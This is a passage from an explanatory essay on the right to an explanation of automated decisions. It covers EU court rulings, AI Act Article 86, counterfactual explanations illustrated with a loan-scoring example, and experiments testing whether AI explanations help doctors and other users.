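In the European Union, such duties come mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when an organisation uses solely automated means to make a decision that seriously affects them. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation of a particular decision, but two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have largely settled the question.

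The 2023 ruling concerned SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. After a lender turned down a woman for a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Without this ruling, an applicant might not have been able to get an explanation from anyone, since the lender didn't know how the agency had calculated the score and the agency could say that it hadn't refused her.

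In February 2025 the court ruled on a case from Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria suggested that she couldn't afford it. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups, reports that the court recognised a genuine right to explanation. The agency had to describe, in an intelligible form, the "procedure and principles" it had actually used to reach its result. Sending her a complicated formula would not be enough. If the agency believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much she may see.

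The EU's AI Act gives people another right when an organisation bases a decision on output from a listed "high-risk" system. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the person affected can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The list includes credit scoring but not fraud detection, according to Leaseurope, a trade association. Unlike the GDPR right, this one doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so it could help an applicant whose bank has an employee weigh the score along with other evidence.

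It is unclear when people can start using Article 86. The AI Act as a whole has applied since 2 August 2026, and lawmakers did not postpone Article 86. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) delayed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. For systems on this list, those rules apply from 2 December 2027. An applicant refused a loan today could argue that her right is already in force. The bank could reply that its model doesn't yet count as high-risk, and it isn't clear from the text who is right. Even after December 2027, the Act will apply to systems already in use by then only if their design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A bank that kept an old model could therefore argue that Article 86 never applied to it.

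Article 86 also applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. BEUC takes this to mean that the GDPR takes precedence wherever it applies. For that reason, according to an opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, Article 86 is likely to have limited practical effect. For now, most European borrowers will do better to rely on the GDPR. Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, reports that in August 2026 the European Parliament was still considering a separate proposal to amend the GDPR.

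### Counterfactual explanations

In the Austrian case, the court suggested that an agency might meet its duty by telling the person how different information about her would have changed the result. Computer scientists call this a *counterfactual explanation*. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed it in 2018 as a way to explain an algorithm's decision without describing its internal workings. To produce one, a program searches for the smallest change to a person's details that would reverse the decision.

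Let x be the applicant's details, x′ a changed version of them, f the model's score and d a measure of how much the two versions differ. If the bank lends at 100 points or more, the program looks for the x′ that

minimises d(x, x′) while keeping f(x′) ≥ 100

The points system from the beginning of this comparison is an example. It adds 30 points for each year in the applicant's job and subtracts 80 for a missed payment in the past year, so she scored 10 with three years and one missed payment. She would get the loan with six years in the job and the same missed payment, which would score 100, or with four years and no missed payment, which would score 120.

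The program reports the smaller of these two changes, and which one is smaller depends on how it measures difference. Suppose each extra year in the job counts as 1 and removing the missed payment counts as w. The first change then has a size of 3 and the second a size of 1 + w. If w is more than 2, the program will report that she would have got the loan with six years in her job. That is true, but it would be poor advice, because if she stays in her job and pays her bills, she will qualify in one year, when the missed payment will be too old to count.

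A counterfactual explanation can't misdescribe the model in the way a simplified formula can, because the bank can enter the changed details and confirm that the score passes. It is also short and doesn't require the bank to publish the whole model. But a model usually has many counterfactuals for each person, and whoever chooses the measure of difference decides which one the applicant sees. Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan pointed out in 2020 that a person often can't make the suggested changes without changing something else. Changing jobs for a higher salary, for example, would raise the applicant's income but reset her years in the job to zero.

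A counterfactual also doesn't show whether the rule is a good one. If the applicant learns that a second credit card would have raised her score, she might get one without becoming any more likely to repay. Partly for this reason, Vredenburgh prefers to tell people what causes borrowers to repay. The advice may also stop applying if the bank replaces its model before she reapplies, and an equally accurate model could have given her different advice in the first place.

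### Whether explanations help the people who receive them

Researchers have invented many ways to explain AI models but have seldom checked whether people understand the explanations. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched titles and abstracts and found 18,254 papers on the subject. Only 253 contained terms that suggested an evaluation with people, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, had carried one out. The true share is probably higher, since a paper can include such a study without using those terms in its abstract. An earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, which Suh and colleagues cite, found that only about one in five had tested its method on users. Some of the evaluations were also very weak, because they asked people whether they thought an output was explainable or compared it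 with an explanation that contained obvious logical mistakes.

In one of the best experiments on whether explanations protect doctors from a faulty model, published in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 US hospital clinicians to read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judge the cause. Without help, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. They then saw predictions from AI models, some of which the researchers had deliberately biased. One, for instance, favoured pneumonia whenever the patient was at least 80. A random half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the patients' X-rays. For the biased models, the heatmaps often highlighted areas that had nothing to do with the diagnosis. The table shows how much each kind of help changed the clinicians' accuracy, in percentage points.

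| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased models did far more harm than the ordinary ones did good. The heatmaps recovered only about a fifth of the loss, a difference that could be due to chance. Two-thirds of the clinicians hadn't known that such models could be systematically biased, so training might have helped them notice the odd heatmaps. They were also judging written cases online, where their answers had no consequences.

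People can miss errors even when they see the whole model. In experiments that Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published in 2021, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some saw a simple formula and its weights, while others saw only the predictions. Those who saw a formula with two features were better at working out what the model would predict. But they were no better at following it when it was right, and people who could see inside the model were worse at noticing when it was badly wrong about an unusual apartment. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers had distracted them, and found that pointing out the unusual details reduced the problem. A researcher with time to study an interpretable model can find a bad rule in it, as happened with asthma and pneumonia, but showing the model to a busy user does not replace that kind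 of study.

Later studies found similar results. In 2024 Drew Prinster and colleagues asked 220 physicians to read chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI. Some saw explanations that marked the relevant area of the image, and others saw similar images from earlier cases. When the advice was right, the physicians who saw marked areas were correct 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for the others. When it was wrong, the rates were 23.6% and 26.1%. The same year, Tirtha Chanda and colleagues reported on 116 dermatologists who diagnosed possible skin cancers, first alone, then with an AI, and then with an AI that explained its answers. The explanations increased their trust in the system and their confidence in their own diagnoses, but didn't make them significantly more accurate than they were with the AI's answers alone.

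Greater trust without greater accuracy is worrying, because justified trust should rise when a system is right and fall when it is wrong. But these experiments all tested people who use a model's advice to make decisions. A loan applicant needs to find out whether the bank has made a mistake about her and what she can do next, and far fewer experiments have measured whether explanations help with that. The results are therefore strong evidence against relying on explanations to catch a model's errors in a hospital, but only indirect evidence about how useful explanations are to applicants.

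Surveys show what the public wants, but they don't settle the question either. In 2022, Anne-Marie Nussberger and colleagues reported seven studies of 2,475 people. Participants consistently preferred AI whose decisions people could understand, especially when the stakes were high or the system was distributing something scarce. But when they had to choose between an interpretable system and a more accurate one, they tended to choose the more accurate one, especially in those same situations. The researchers told participants how accurate each system was and asked them to imagine its use. Someone who has just been refused a loan doesn't know how accurate the bank's model is for people like her, and may weigh accuracy against interpretability differently.

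### The dispute over post hoc explanations

Most explanations of opaque models are post hoc approximations. Boris Babic and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2021 that medicine should not require them. According to HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*, they consider the apparent benefit "fool's gold". The opaque model still makes the decision, so a simple explanation gives a doctor a false impression of understanding it, which they call "ersatz understanding". They add that tiny changes to an image can produce very different explanations, and that a system with several opaque parts may need a chain of partial explanations, which makes it hard to hold anyone accountable.

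*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, published in the bioethics journal *Hastings Center Report*, accepts that these explanations only approximate the model but argues that they are still useful. They can give doctors a functional understanding of the system, meaning a sense of how it tends to behave, help doctors and AI make more accurate decisions together, and help doctors justify those decisions.

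The claim about understanding is plausible. A map helps people find their way even though it leaves out most of a city, and a formula that matches a model most of the time can similarly teach a doctor what the model usually responds to. But the doctor also needs to know where the formula fails, and Babic and colleagues are right that a neat explanation can hide this.

The experiments provide limited support for the claim about accuracy. Marking the relevant area of an X-ray seems to help doctors when the AI is right, but neither that study nor the one with biased models showed that explanations reliably protect doctors when the AI is wrong. Whether explanations help overall would then depend on how often the AI makes mistakes, and a hospital would have to test the doctors and the system together to find out.

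Explanations are more useful for justifying a medical decision than Babic's criticism suggests, because a doctor can check them against the patient. If a heatmap points to a shadow on the lung and the doctor sees the shadow too, the shadow supports the diagnosis even if the model was responding to something else. A loan applicant can confirm that she missed a payment, but she can't confirm that the bank refused her because of it, and an explanation that names the wrong reason won't help her appeal.

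Babic and colleagues recommend using an interpretable model from the start in some cases, such as when more patients need dialysis than a hospital has machines. The model would have clear rules and reasons, and they would accept some loss of accuracy to make the procedure fair. A bank that ranks loan applicants is in a similar position, and may be able to use an interpretable model without losing much accuracy.
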